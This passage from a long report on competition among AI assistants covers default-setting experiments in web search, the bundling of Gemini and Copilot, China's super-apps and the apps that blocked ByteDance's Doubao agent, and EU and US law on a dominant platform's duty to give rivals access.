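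### Why offering a choice changes so little

A field experiment on web search helps explain the weak results in Europe. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers, 1,461 of whom stayed in the final sample. About 96% mostly used Google. The experiment began in spring 2024, and a browser extension recorded which search engine participants used until two months later.

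The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of Google's users picked Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Of the few people who started on Bing, 14% picked Google, so putting a choice screen on every device might even help Google.

The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. Bing's share of their searches reached 31% among those offered $1, 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. Many people therefore had only a weak preference for Google, while others wouldn't leave it even for $25. After the two weeks, the researchers asked everyone in this group to choose again, without payment. Of those who had switched for $10, 33% chose to stay with Bing. In a later survey of people who had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected.

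The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to change back. Two months later, those who had completed the switch still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Among those who had stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

Search quality affected people's choices less than one might expect. For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page. They rated Bing lower, but its share of their searches fell by only about 3 percentage points. That drop could have been chance, though the true effect could also be as large as 9 points.

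Allcott and colleagues then built a model to predict what different policies would do. If Google is the default, Bing's share is

s = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

where φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default, q is how much better or worse they believe Bing to be, and c is the cost of switching. S gives the fraction of attentive people who would choose Bing at that perceived difference in quality, after subtracting the cost of switching. The researchers put φ at 34% and c at less than half a cent for each two-week period. Fewer than 3% of attentive Chrome users would choose Bing before trying it, but about 18% would afterwards.

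If Bing became the default on Chrome, it would keep the 34% of users who never reconsider and win 18% of the other 66%, or 12 points, for a total of 46% of Chrome users. But many of those who never reconsider would be stuck with a search engine they like less. Across all desktop users, the model predicts the following:

| Policy | Google's share | Yearly gain or loss per user |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | none |
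| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Bing becomes the default everywhere | 50.0% | −$73 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| Everyone is attentive, well informed and can switch freely | 75.7% | +$5.92 |

Even if people chose attentively and knew both products, Google would keep about three quarters of the market. But a remedy that lets people try the alternative first would do far more than a screen that asks them to choose between Google and a product they don't know.

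The data-sharing estimate comes from 43,991 search phrases that were new to Bing. As Bing received more searches for a phrase, people clicked on the top result more often, but each doubling of the data raised the click rate by about the same small amount. With Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, which most Google users would not notice because they don't use Bing. Allcott and colleagues call this part of the study more speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and only on new phrases. A search engine much smaller than Bing would probably gain more, because it would start with much less data.

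All the participants used desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, one had consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the search logs.

In the experiment, most Google users had never tried Bing, whereas over a billion people already use ChatGPT. Google, which can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, is the challenger in assistants. If people who try a product often stay with it, preinstalling Gemini probably takes users from ChatGPT and makes the market less concentrated. Once Gemini leads, the same arrangement would protect it from newcomers that nobody has tried.

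### Gemini and Copilot

Bundling alone hasn't decided which assistant leads. ChatGPT is the most used assistant, although OpenAI doesn't have its own phone operating system. Copilot comes with Windows but isn't among the three most used.

ICLE's account of EU law implies that an authority bringing a tying case over Gemini would have to show that Gemini is a separate product, that Google dominates the market for the product it ties Gemini to, that customers have no real choice to take that product without Gemini, and that the tie can exclude rivals. Gemini is plainly a separate product, since people seek out assistants separately, and the Android decision already found Google dominant in phone operating systems and app stores. Whether phone makers have a real choice depends on Google's contracts. In the United States, the judge in the Google search case has already barred exclusive distribution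 deals for Gemini.

Exclusion would be the hardest part to prove. ICLE argues that the test is whether rivals can offset preinstallation through quality, innovation or other routes to users. ChatGPT evidently can, but a start-up with a few million users may not be able to. An authority would have a stronger case if it showed that a tie drove out small developers that might have grown, as in the example of the rival left with 20% of users.

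In January 2025, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its consumer Microsoft 365 plans, which include Word and Excel, and raised the US price by $3 a month. A cheaper plan without Copilot still existed, but Australia's competition and consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had hidden that option from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds. Because this is a consumer-protection case, the regulator doesn't have to prove that the bundle harmed other assistants.

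Businesses have mostly had to buy the full version of Copilot as an extra. Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats in January 2026, about 3% of its paid Microsoft 365 business seats. Microsoft's easy access to these customers evidently didn't persuade most of them to pay. If Microsoft instead included the full version in every business plan, the closest European precedent would be the case about Teams, its workplace chat product. In September 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's commitment to sell its office software without Teams at a lower price. The discount matters because the version of Windows without a media player failed when it cost as much as the full one.

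### Siri and the suit against Apple and OpenAI

Apple controls the iPhone but chose to build its new assistant on Google's models. In January, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration under which Google's Gemini models and cloud technology would be the basis for Apple's own models, including those behind Siri (Google, 2026). The companies didn't disclose a price, but The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* cites reports of about $1 billion a year.

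Google pays to be the default search engine on other companies' devices and browsers, and Allcott and colleagues put the total at $26 billion a year. With Siri, Apple reportedly pays Google for the technology and keeps the relationship with the user. Apple can also change suppliers more easily than a phone owner can change phones. The agreement therefore gives Google less control than its search deals do, and it isn't a tie by Google. But it puts Google's technology behind the built-in assistants on both major phone systems and gives Apple less reason to develop a competing model.

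Apple hasn't made Siri the only option. Mendes (2026) reports in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that the new Siri app opens with Siri but lets users switch quickly to ChatGPT. In September, Lovejoy (2026) reported in *iOS 27 code shows you may be able to replace Siri AI* that Apple's code pointed to a way to replace Siri with Claude or ChatGPT, though companies sometimes abandon features that appear in code.

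Apple's earlier decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone led to the main American lawsuit over a default assistant. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, which develops the assistant Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that the two had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots by making ChatGPT the only assistant built into the iPhone. Apple and OpenAI replied that the arrangement was never exclusive (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

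On 14 September 2026, Musk's companies asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The claims against OpenAI continue. The court has since refused to let OpenAI see the confidential settlement, finding it irrelevant to the remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. We can't infer from the withdrawal whether Apple broke the law. The alleged alliance looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Apple now uses Gemini for Siri and is suing OpenAI over trade secrets.

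### Why assistants may not repeat the browser wars

Chan and colleagues at the consultancy Bates White see an obvious parallel between Netscape and OpenAI. Both surprised a much larger company, which then used its existing products to catch up. But a browser, unlike an assistant, costs almost nothing to supply to one more user.

That makes a default position more expensive to exploit. Suppose the €10 from each user in the earlier example is income before computing costs, and each user costs €4 a year to serve. A company that owns the default and has 80 million active users then spends €320 million a year serving them. Microsoft had no comparable bill for Internet Explorer. If users bring in less than they cost, the company also has no advertising profit to capture, so the motive for tying that Choi and Jeon describe disappears until the assistant earns more from each user.

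But the same costs hurt the rival more. It now keeps only €6 from each user and needs 83 million users to cover its fixed costs, up from 50 million. Google has an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic because it can pay for free use out of its search profits and designs its own chips. Chan and colleagues expect these costs to push the industry towards a few large providers. So the cost of each query makes a company less likely to win simply by giving everyone an assistant, but it also reduces the number of companies that can compete.

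Their argument from user behaviour is less convincing. They consider a single winner less likely because people use several assistants, and they doubt that defaults will lock people in when any assistant is available through a browser. But in the survey they cite, only one in five AI users has more than one app. They also describe the cost of switching browsers in the 1990s as minimal, yet Internet Explorer won. Allcott and colleagues likewise found almost no switching cost in search, but defaults still had large effects because people didn't pay attention or had never tried the alternative.

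Chan and colleagues make a stronger argument about the pace of change. Browsers improved through roughly yearly releases, while AI companies can overtake one another within months, and skilled researchers can leave to start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. But large companies can then hire those researchers. Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection $650 million in a licensing deal while hiring most of its staff.

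### What users gain from integration

An assistant that comes with the phone can read the train time in its user's calendar and book a taxi without asking her to copy anything. ICLE argues that such integration can improve quality and save effort, and that antitrust authorities shouldn't assume it will harm competition in a market still changing quickly. New companies integrate their products too, as OpenAI does with the apps inside ChatGPT.

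Integration can also lower prices, because separate companies each add their own profit margin. Suppose it costs €4 a month to run a subscriber's assistant, nobody will pay more than €14, and demand rises steadily as the price falls. A cloud company with no competitors would charge the developer €9 per subscriber, and the developer would charge subscribers €11.50. A single company that did both jobs would charge subscribers €9 and sell twice as many subscriptions. The saving is smaller if cloud companies compete or the developer can negotiate a better deal, as the largest developers can.

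These benefits justify building an assistant into a phone, but not stopping users from replacing it. The Microsoft settlement left Internet Explorer in Windows but was meant to give other browsers a fair chance. Doing the same for an assistant is harder, because a rival would need access to the user's messages, location and other apps. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would withhold its new Siri from iPhones and iPads in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blames regulators for rejecting its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. European iPhone owners therefore went without the integrated assistant, at least for a time, and its rivals did not gain equal access.

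## What do the super-app cases predict for AI assistants?

A super-app is one app that combines messaging, payments and many third-party services. The two best known are China's WeChat, owned by Tencent, and Alipay, owned by Ant Group. Many people there already use them for what AI assistants are meant to do, such as ordering food, hailing a taxi or paying a bill without opening a separate app for each. They show how one company can become the intermediary between people and most of the services they use, and how courts and regulators respond. Since December 2025 they have also shown what happens when another company's AI agent tries to use them.

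### How WeChat and Alipay grew

Tencent launched WeChat in January 2011 as a free messaging app for phones. Tencent already owned QQ, China's main messaging program for desktop computers, and let people find their QQ contacts on the new app. WeChat passed 100 million users in about 14 months. In 2012 Tencent added a feed of friends' posts and let publishers and businesses create accounts, which gave people more reasons to open the app every day.

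WeChat added payments in 2013, but few people had a reason to give a messaging app their bank details. At Lunar New Year in 2014, Tencent let users send each other digital versions of the red envelopes of cash that Chinese families exchange at the holiday. Anyone who wanted to withdraw the money had to link a bank card. Shops could later accept WeChat payments by taping a printed QR code next to the till.

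In 2017 Tencent added mini-programs, which are small apps that open inside WeChat without installation. A taxi firm, for example, builds one to Tencent's specifications, and Tencent reviews it before release. Passengers sign in with their WeChat accounts and pay with WeChat Pay. *WeChat May Become AI Gatekeeper for 1.4 Billion China Users*, from the investor newsletter voiceofcontext, reports that millions of mini-programs now serve close to 900 million people a month. WeChat as a whole had 1.45 billion monthly accounts in September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026).

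Alipay began with payments. Alibaba created it in 2003 because buyers on its new shopping site, Taobao, didn't trust sellers they had never met. Alipay held the buyer's money until the goods arrived. It later added utility bills, shop payments, an investment fund and its own mini-programs. It also tried to add social features, but people kept talking to their friends on WeChat.

### Friends, payments and data

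WeChat's messaging business grew through network effects among people, because a messaging app is useless to someone whose friends aren't on it. If 90% of people use WeChat, a WeChat user who wants to start a group chat with five friends has a 59% chance that all five use it too. On a rival app that 30% of people use, the chance is 0.2%. Friends tend to choose the same apps, so a real rival would do better, but still be at a large disadvantage.

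Payment apps also have a network effect, since each becomes more useful to shoppers as more shops accept it, and the reverse, but this didn't produce a single winner in China. Alipay handled about four fifths of the country's mobile payments in 2014. By 2020, the research firm Analysys put Alipay's share at about 55% and Tencent's at about 39%. Tencent could gain share because its users already had WeChat open and a shop could easily display two QR codes.

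Mini-programs then tied the services to the app. Developers built them there because the app already had the users, and the services gave users less reason to leave.

Data seems to have mattered least in the super-apps' early growth. Group chats and red envelopes work without data from millions of earlier ones. Ant later used payment records to decide whom to lend to, and Alibaba used shopping records to rank products, but both companies already had their users by then. This is an inference from the order of events, and no experiment has separated the causes. Still, it makes the super-apps poor evidence for the data network effects that people fear in assistants.

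### Why an 80% share didn't make Tencent dominant

The courts considered Tencent's power over messaging in a case about QQ. In October 2010 the security-software company Qihoo released a tool that changed how QQ worked on users' computers and could block its advertisements. In response, Tencent announced that QQ would no longer run on computers with Qihoo's software. The government intervened, and Tencent backed down within days. Qihoo then sued Tencent for abuse of dominance.

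China's Supreme People's Court rejected the claim in October 2014. It defined the market as instant messaging in mainland China, on both computers and phones. Because QQ was free, the court suggested testing for a drop in quality instead of a small price increase. It also held that a court with direct evidence of exclusion doesn't always have to define the market precisely.

Tencent had more than 80% of that market. Chinese law presumes dominance at 50% but lets a company rebut the presumption, and the court found that Tencent had done so. People could use several messaging programs at once, new ones kept appearing, and rivals gained users during the block, which the court treated as lasting one day.

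The leading developers of AI assistants could make the same arguments today. The court was right that QQ's lead was vulnerable, but Tencent also owned WeChat, the app that overtook QQ, so it kept the market.

In a separate case that year, the same court upheld an order for Qihoo to pay Tencent 5 million yuan for unfair competition because Qihoo's tool had interfered with QQ. That ruling may matter more for agents, which can also act on other companies' software without permission.

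### Exclusive merchants and blocked links

Chinese regulators became much tougher in 2021. That April the competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China. Since 2015 Alibaba had forbidden some merchants to open shops on rival platforms or join their sales events. It rewarded merchants who complied and punished others, for instance by ranking their products lower in search results.

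SAMR found Alibaba dominant in online retail platform services, although its share of platform revenue had fallen from 86% in 2015 to 71% in 2019. Unlike the court in the QQ case, SAMR gave weight to the difficulty of switching, because merchants who left would lose their customers, reviews and sales records. It concluded that exclusivity had weakened rival platforms, limited merchants' choices and harmed consumers. It ordered Alibaba to end the exclusivity and file compliance reports for three years.

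A company that threatened to hide any taxi firm on its assistant that also worked with a rival assistant would be doing much the same thing. SAMR's reasoning would fit that case well if the company's assistant was dominant. It would be less useful against a company whose assistant simply favoured one taxi firm over another.

In September 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave the large platforms until the 17th to stop blocking one another's links. Until then, someone sharing a Taobao product with a friend on WeChat couldn't send a link that opened normally. Taobao instead gave the sender a string of text, which the friend had to copy into the Taobao app.

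Tencent began letting users open outside links in one-to-one chats that day, and extended this to group chats in stages. Taobao didn't start accepting WeChat Pay generally until September 2024. The order therefore had some effect, but slowly, and it applied to links that a person taps. It didn't require Tencent to let another company's software read a chat, or Alibaba to let such software place an order.

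### The American case for super-apps

The US government has treated super-apps as a source of competition. The Department of Justice, 15 states and the District of Columbia sued Apple in March 2024, alleging that it illegally maintained a monopoly in smartphones. They also allege that Apple suppressed super-apps because these apps make phones interchangeable. If a person's messages, payments and taxi bookings are all in one app, she can replace her iPhone with an Android phone, sign in and keep using the same services.

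According to the complaint, Apple made developers show mini-programs in a plain text list and kept them from using its payment system. The complaint quotes an Apple manager who warned that allowing super-apps would "let the barbarians in at the gate". Apple denies breaking the law. It has since loosened its rules, and in November 2025 it announced that it would cut its commission to 15% on sales in qualifying mini-programs.

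The judge refused to dismiss the suit in June 2025, ruling only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. The case then moved to gathering evidence, and a trial was still far off.

The government's account of Apple's motive is plausible, but Apple's rules may not explain why America has no super-app like WeChat. The rules didn't apply to Android phones, and no American super-app became popular there either. Another reason may be that Americans already had bank cards that nearly every shop accepted. But a developer that can't offer mini-programs to iPhone users loses much of the American market, so Apple's rules could have discouraged investment in super-apps for Android too.

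An AI agent that works on any phone would threaten Apple in the same way. It would also threaten super-apps, because a user who asks an agent for a taxi doesn't need to care which super-app the taxi firm is in.

### ByteDance's agent tries to use everyone's apps

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tested that idea on 1 December 2025, when it and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a prototype phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and sold out. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes a ByteDance demonstration in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and reserved restaurant tables. The assistant could operate Taobao, its competitors JD.com and Pinduoduo, and the travel app Trip.com.

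The assistant captured an image of the screen, worked out what each button did, and then simulated taps, swipes and typing, so the shops didn't have to build anything for it. It could control apps this way because ZTE had granted it INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that phone makers normally reserve for their own system software, according to Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*.

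The day after the launch, users began reporting that WeChat had logged them out and warned of an abnormal login environment. The apps of two big state banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told customers to turn the assistant off before continuing. Taobao, Alipay and Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* also restricted the phone's users. Tencent said it had taken no deliberate action and that the assistant had probably triggered existing security controls.

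ByteDance retreated quickly. It removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat on 3 December, and two days later announced limits on its use in financial apps, games and apps that pay users for activity (符, 2026, *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*).

ByteDance launched the second version of the assistant, a consumer edition, on 14 September 2026, and ZTE's Nubia brand began selling a phone with it, the NaviX Ultra, two days later. In one of ByteDance's examples, a user says "Book me a car to the office" (Ma, 2026, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*). The assistant now connects to an app through an agreed interface if the app offers one, and simulates taps if it doesn't.

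ByteDance also gave app developers 30 days to refuse simulated taps. During that period, the agent wouldn't operate any app whose developer hadn't agreed. Afterwards, ByteDance would gradually begin treating silence as permission, depending on the app's risk. When reporters tried the phone on its first day, it couldn't act inside WeChat, Taobao or the food-delivery app Meituan, but it could use ByteDance's own products, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包手机二代”落地* (2026).

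By the end of the 30 days, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*; Chinese outlets counted 155. Tencent accounted for 65 of the 151, Alibaba's group for 23, the video company Kuaishou for 14 and Meituan for 11. Two large banks, all three big telecom operators and the AI assistants DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. So did Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, so the agent couldn't book that car to the office through its app.

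### Security or commercial rivalry?

The security concerns are real because an agent that reads the whole screen can see passwords, chats and bank balances, and a bank can't easily distinguish the agent's taps from a customer's or a thief's. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that one user's bank balance appeared on the Doubao phone and on other devices signed in to the same account. ByteDance replied that the assistant acted only with the user's explicit consent, made no payments, and didn't store screen content in the cloud or train models on it.

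The commercial motive is just as clear. Suppose a food-delivery app earns 2 yuan in commission on each order and 1 yuan from restaurants that pay for prominent placement. If agents placed all the orders, nobody would see the paid placements, and the app would need 50% more orders to earn the same amount. If an agent controlled enough customers, the company running it could later demand part of the commission as well.

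The engineer Qin Xiang argues in 虎嗅's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) that platforms will negotiate over commissions and fees but are much less willing to give up their relationships with users, their data, their power to recommend products or their place as the first app people open.

A competing phone helps separate the two motives. In October the Chinese AI company StepFun released a phone whose agent connects to apps through interfaces that their owners agree to provide, rather than by simulating taps. That answers most of the security objection, and more than 100 apps joined. But WeChat, Taobao and ByteDance's own video app, Douyin, were not among the first partners, according to *150多款App拒绝“豆包手机”，智能体争夺超级应用，从抢流量转向谈合作* (母, 2026). Meituan opened its errand service to StepFun but not its food delivery service.

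Security may explain why apps refused simulated taps, but it can't fully explain why the biggest apps also stayed out of a system that let them choose what to share. Even Douyin stayed out, although its owner, ByteDance, was asking other companies to accept an agent of its own. Alipay's behavior also fits with security being only part of the reason. It refused Doubao but lets StepFun's agent call on Alipay's own assistant, which can recommend a product, place the order and take the payment. Alipay gets the transaction this way without letting an outsider operate its app.

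### WeChat builds its own agent

In June 2026, meanwhile, Tencent began testing Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat that works only with permission. When a user asks for an iced coffee, Xiaowei opens a coffee chain's mini-program and selects the drink. The user then confirms the order and pays by hand (数智前线, *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？*, 2026).

Both the user and the mini-program's developer have to agree before Tencent's system can use a mini-program. The developer of a simple service can switch on a setting that lets the system analyse the mini-program and operate it. For shopping, medical or government services, the developer can build a dedicated interface and decide which functions to expose. JD.com, Meituan and the travel company Ctrip were among the first 13 testers. Tencent could recruit services this way because it had spent nearly a decade getting them to build mini-programs to its specifications,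 whereas ByteDance had no comparable collection.

A second part of the plan connects WeChat to phone assistants. Using an agent-to-agent protocol, a phone's assistant can pass a request to WeChat's agent and get the result. Honor was the first phone maker to adopt it. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo were set to follow, which reversed Tencent's earlier reluctance to open the app.

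This makes WeChat more open than it was in 2025. But a phone's assistant can use WeChat only for what Tencent permits, and Tencent decides which coffee chain WeChat offers first.

Xiaowei had 30 million daily users by November, when Tencent first published a figure. That is about 2% of WeChat's monthly accounts, but the share is a poor measure of demand because Tencent was still limiting who could use Xiaowei.

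### Regulators have mostly watched

When the refusal list came out in October, no Chinese regulator had publicly ordered apps to give Doubao access or banned it from requesting access. Industry contacts in Beijing had told Sacks that officials wanted to observe the first phone before deciding how to intervene. *China regulatory update*, the law firm CMS's review of enforcement up to April 2026, covers an antitrust investigation of Trip.com and a meeting at which SAMR warned seven platforms about their promotions, but does not mention blocked agents.

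Existing rules give the apps some support. On the day the first phone launched, an industry standards committee published guidelines prohibiting agents from imitating a user to get around an app's verification measures. The committee also called for agents to have permission from both the user and the app, but admitted that such a system would take time to build.

The government has since turned to common standards. In May 2026 three agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines include plans for digital identities, a registration system and shared protocols, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. China's first national standard for connecting agents followed in June. Such standards make connections easier to build, but an agent that uses one still can't connect to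 WeChat unless Tencent allows it. The 2021 order on links went further because it required companies to stop blocking them.

### Will assistants replace super-apps or become them?

One prediction is that an assistant will become the next super-app. People would open it every day to ask questions, then start paying through it, and businesses would build services inside it. Alibaba is trying this with its assistant, Qwen. In January it connected Qwen to Taobao, Alipay and its map and travel services, and in June it let outside companies such as KFC and Luckin Coffee offer their own agents inside Qwen. *AI大模型竞争迎来下半场* (沈, 2026) reports that more than 130 million people used Qwen for tasks around the Spring Festival. Chinese platforms were promoting their assistants heavily at the time, so many of those people may only have been trying it out.

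The opposite prediction is that agents will undermine super-apps by working across them. A super-app is convenient because everything is in one place. If an agent can compare Taobao with JD.com and pay with whichever service is cheapest, that convenience matters much less, and the super-app becomes a supplier that users rarely see. Doubao's first version showed that this was technically possible. According to *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* (Hsiao, 2026), the question is now whether the apps will let agents use them.

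So far, events in China better fit a third prediction, from Wang Lingyi's June article in 虎嗅, *微信AI这一步，正在重排中国AI的入口战* (2026). Wang expects each super-app to develop its own agent, with Tencent's strongest in everyday services and Alibaba's in shopping, and doesn't expect a single super-agent soon. The October refusals support this view, and 中国商报's *对豆包“说不” 互联网巨头争夺AI流量入口* (2026) notes that Tencent and Alibaba rejected Doubao while building their own agent systems.

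This arrangement could break down if a regulator ordered access, or if enough services decided that they would gain more customers through agents than they would lose. But an agent that did away with the super-apps could take their place. If everyone reached Taobao and JD.com through Doubao, ByteDance would have the position Tencent and Alibaba are now defending.

### What carries over to assistants

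Control of the entry point is the feature of super-apps that applies most directly to AI assistants, and an assistant could use it to steer users more strongly than a super-app does. Someone who searches WeChat for taxis sees several mini-programs, while an agent may show her only one.

The super-apps' experience with payments applies less well outside China. WeChat and Alipay gained users' trust and bank details partly because many Chinese shoppers had no convenient way to pay online. An American assistant can start selling sooner because shops already accept cards, but so can its rivals. Payment companies can also serve several assistants at once, as Alipay is trying to do.

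Assistants can collect services as WeChat collected mini-programs, but keeping those services exclusive may be harder. A WeChat mini-program runs only in WeChat, so a taxi firm that also wants to be in Alipay has to adapt it. A connection built on an open standard such as the Model Context Protocol can serve several assistants with much less extra work. That work would grow if each assistant added its own requirements for sign-in, payment and ranking.

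A standalone assistant isn't protected by ties between friends, which did most to protect WeChat, because a person can move from ChatGPT to Claude without persuading anyone else to switch. WeChat's managers concluded in December 2025 that AI couldn't replace social relationships and could help only with information and efficiency, according to a report summarised in CnTechPost's *Tencent plans to launch AI model and agent for WeChat in 2026*. An assistant inside a messaging app does benefit from its users' ties to their friends. Xiaowei can already send a message or a red envelope to a user's friend, which an outside assistant can do only if Tencent lets it.

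Standalone assistants could also develop such ties if people's agents start dealing with one another. Six friends whose agents arrange a dinner could each use a different assistant if the agents shared an open protocol. If the leading developer kept its protocol private, the friends would all need the same assistant.

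## When must a dominant platform give rival assistants access?

Chinese regulators have so far let Tencent decide which outside assistants may use WeChat. The European Commission, by contrast, ordered Meta in June 2026 to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp. Such orders are rare because American and European law generally let even a dominant company choose its customers.

The main exception is for essential facilities, which are assets that rivals need to compete and can't reasonably duplicate. In 1912, for example, the US Supreme Court made the railways that jointly owned the bridges and terminals at St Louis admit their competitors on fair terms. A developer that wants to put its assistant inside WhatsApp has to argue either that WhatsApp is an essential facility or that the law no longer requires it to be one.

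### American law after *Trinko*

The usual American test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals case. AT&T owned most local telephone networks and competed with MCI in long-distance calls. MCI needed the local lines to reach its callers, and AT&T refused some of the connections. The court required MCI to show four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
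3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI won its access claim against AT&T because it couldn't realistically lay a second set of wires to every home, and AT&T could have connected MCI without harming its own service.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court reached a similar result by looking at the dominant company's motive. The company owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the ticket after the smaller company rejected a low fixed share of the revenue, and then refused to sell that company lift tickets even at the full retail price. The smaller company's share of Aspen's skiing fell from 20.5% to 11% over four years. The Court upheld the damages award because a company that gives up profitable sales is probably trying to weaken a rival.

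The Court narrowed this exception sharply in *Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required the telephone company Verizon to let rivals use its local network. A law firm that bought its phone service from one of those rivals alleged that Verizon was filling rivals' orders slowly to drive their customers away. The Court held that this didn't violate antitrust law. Verizon had never sold this access voluntarily, so the Court couldn't infer an anticompetitive motive from a decision to stop selling it. The Court said *Aspen* was "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It also said it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine, which lower courts had developed, and it neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine in this case. It considered the doctrine unnecessary where a regulator can already order sharing.

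Lower courts now usually ask whether the company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, and whether doing so made sense only as a way to exclude a rival. In 2021 a federal judge applied this approach to Facebook (now Meta), which had refused to let competing apps connect to its platform. The judge ruled that a general policy of refusing competitors was lawful. Withdrawing access from a particular app might be unlawful, the judge found, but Facebook had done that too long ago for the government to obtain an order. An American developer whose assistant was shut out of WhatsApp would have to overcome that reasoning.

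### How Europe relaxed its test

The EU's traditional test comes from *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted its much larger rival, Mediaprint, to deliver the paper through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm asking for access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

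The publisher could still sell its paper by post and in shops. It also couldn't argue that it was too small to afford its own network, because the test was whether a newspaper as big as its rival could viably run a second one. An assistant developer with 200,000 users would face the same difficulty in arguing that it couldn't afford to build another WhatsApp.

The Court of Justice of the EU relaxed this test in February 2025 in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). The energy company Enel had released an Italian app, JuicePass, for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security concerns and limited resources. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined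 Google more than €102 million.

The Court ruled that the *Bronner* requirement of indispensability applies only to infrastructure that a dominant firm owns and developed solely for its own business. Google had developed Android Auto for other companies' apps too, so access did not have to be indispensable. It was enough that access would make JuicePass more attractive to consumers. Google would have had a good defence if the requirement had applied, because drivers were using JuicePass more and more without Android Auto (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025).

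Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) derives four conditions from the judgment. The platform's owner must be dominant and must refuse access. The refusal must be capable of excluding, obstructing or delaying a product that at least potentially competes with one of the owner's. It must also depart from competition on the merits in a way that could harm consumers. Google Maps didn't show charging stations at the time, but the possibility that it would was enough to count as potential competition.

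The owner can still refuse if it proves that access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise, if no suitable template exists, the owner must build one within a reasonable time, though it may charge for this in some circumstances.

### Does forced sharing discourage investment?

Suppose a company can spend €100 million on a delivery network that has a 50% chance of working. If the network works and the company keeps it to itself, the company earns €250 million. The expected return is €125 million, so the company builds it. If the company expects a court to make it share the network with rivals that will take €80 million of those earnings, the expected return falls to €85 million and the company doesn't build it. The rivals may also drop plans for their own networks. The courts in *Bronner* and *Trinko* relied on this kind of argument.

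The argument is weaker if rivals have to pay for access. If they pay €60 million, the company's expected return is €115 million and it builds after all.

In *Android Auto*, the Court of Justice reasoned that a company that builds a platform for outsiders has already decided that sharing it is worthwhile, so a duty to admit one more outsider doesn't undermine its original plan. This argument is more convincing for the charging app in that case than for a rival assistant. Meta opened WhatsApp to businesses because airlines and shops make it more useful, but ChatGPT may take users from Meta AI.

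Outside developers also invest in the platform. A developer that builds an assistant around WhatsApp loses much of its work if Meta removes the assistant, and fewer developers will build one if Meta can remove it whenever it becomes popular.

The ruling could still encourage companies to keep new platforms closed from the start. Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access and the DMA's Centralised Enforcement* raises this possibility but responds that platforms depend on bringing different groups of users together. That is true of a whole messaging service or operating system, but less true of a single feature, such as the wake word that starts an assistant, which a phone maker can reserve for itself with little loss.

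### Meta shuts rival assistants out of WhatsApp

The WhatsApp Business API connects a company's own systems to WhatsApp, so that an airline, for example, can send a boarding pass. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity used it to offer their assistants, as did the developers of smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke. People could message these assistants as they would a friend. Meta charges businesses for certain messages, such as advertisements and delivery notices, but its price list didn't cover the ordinary replies assistants send.

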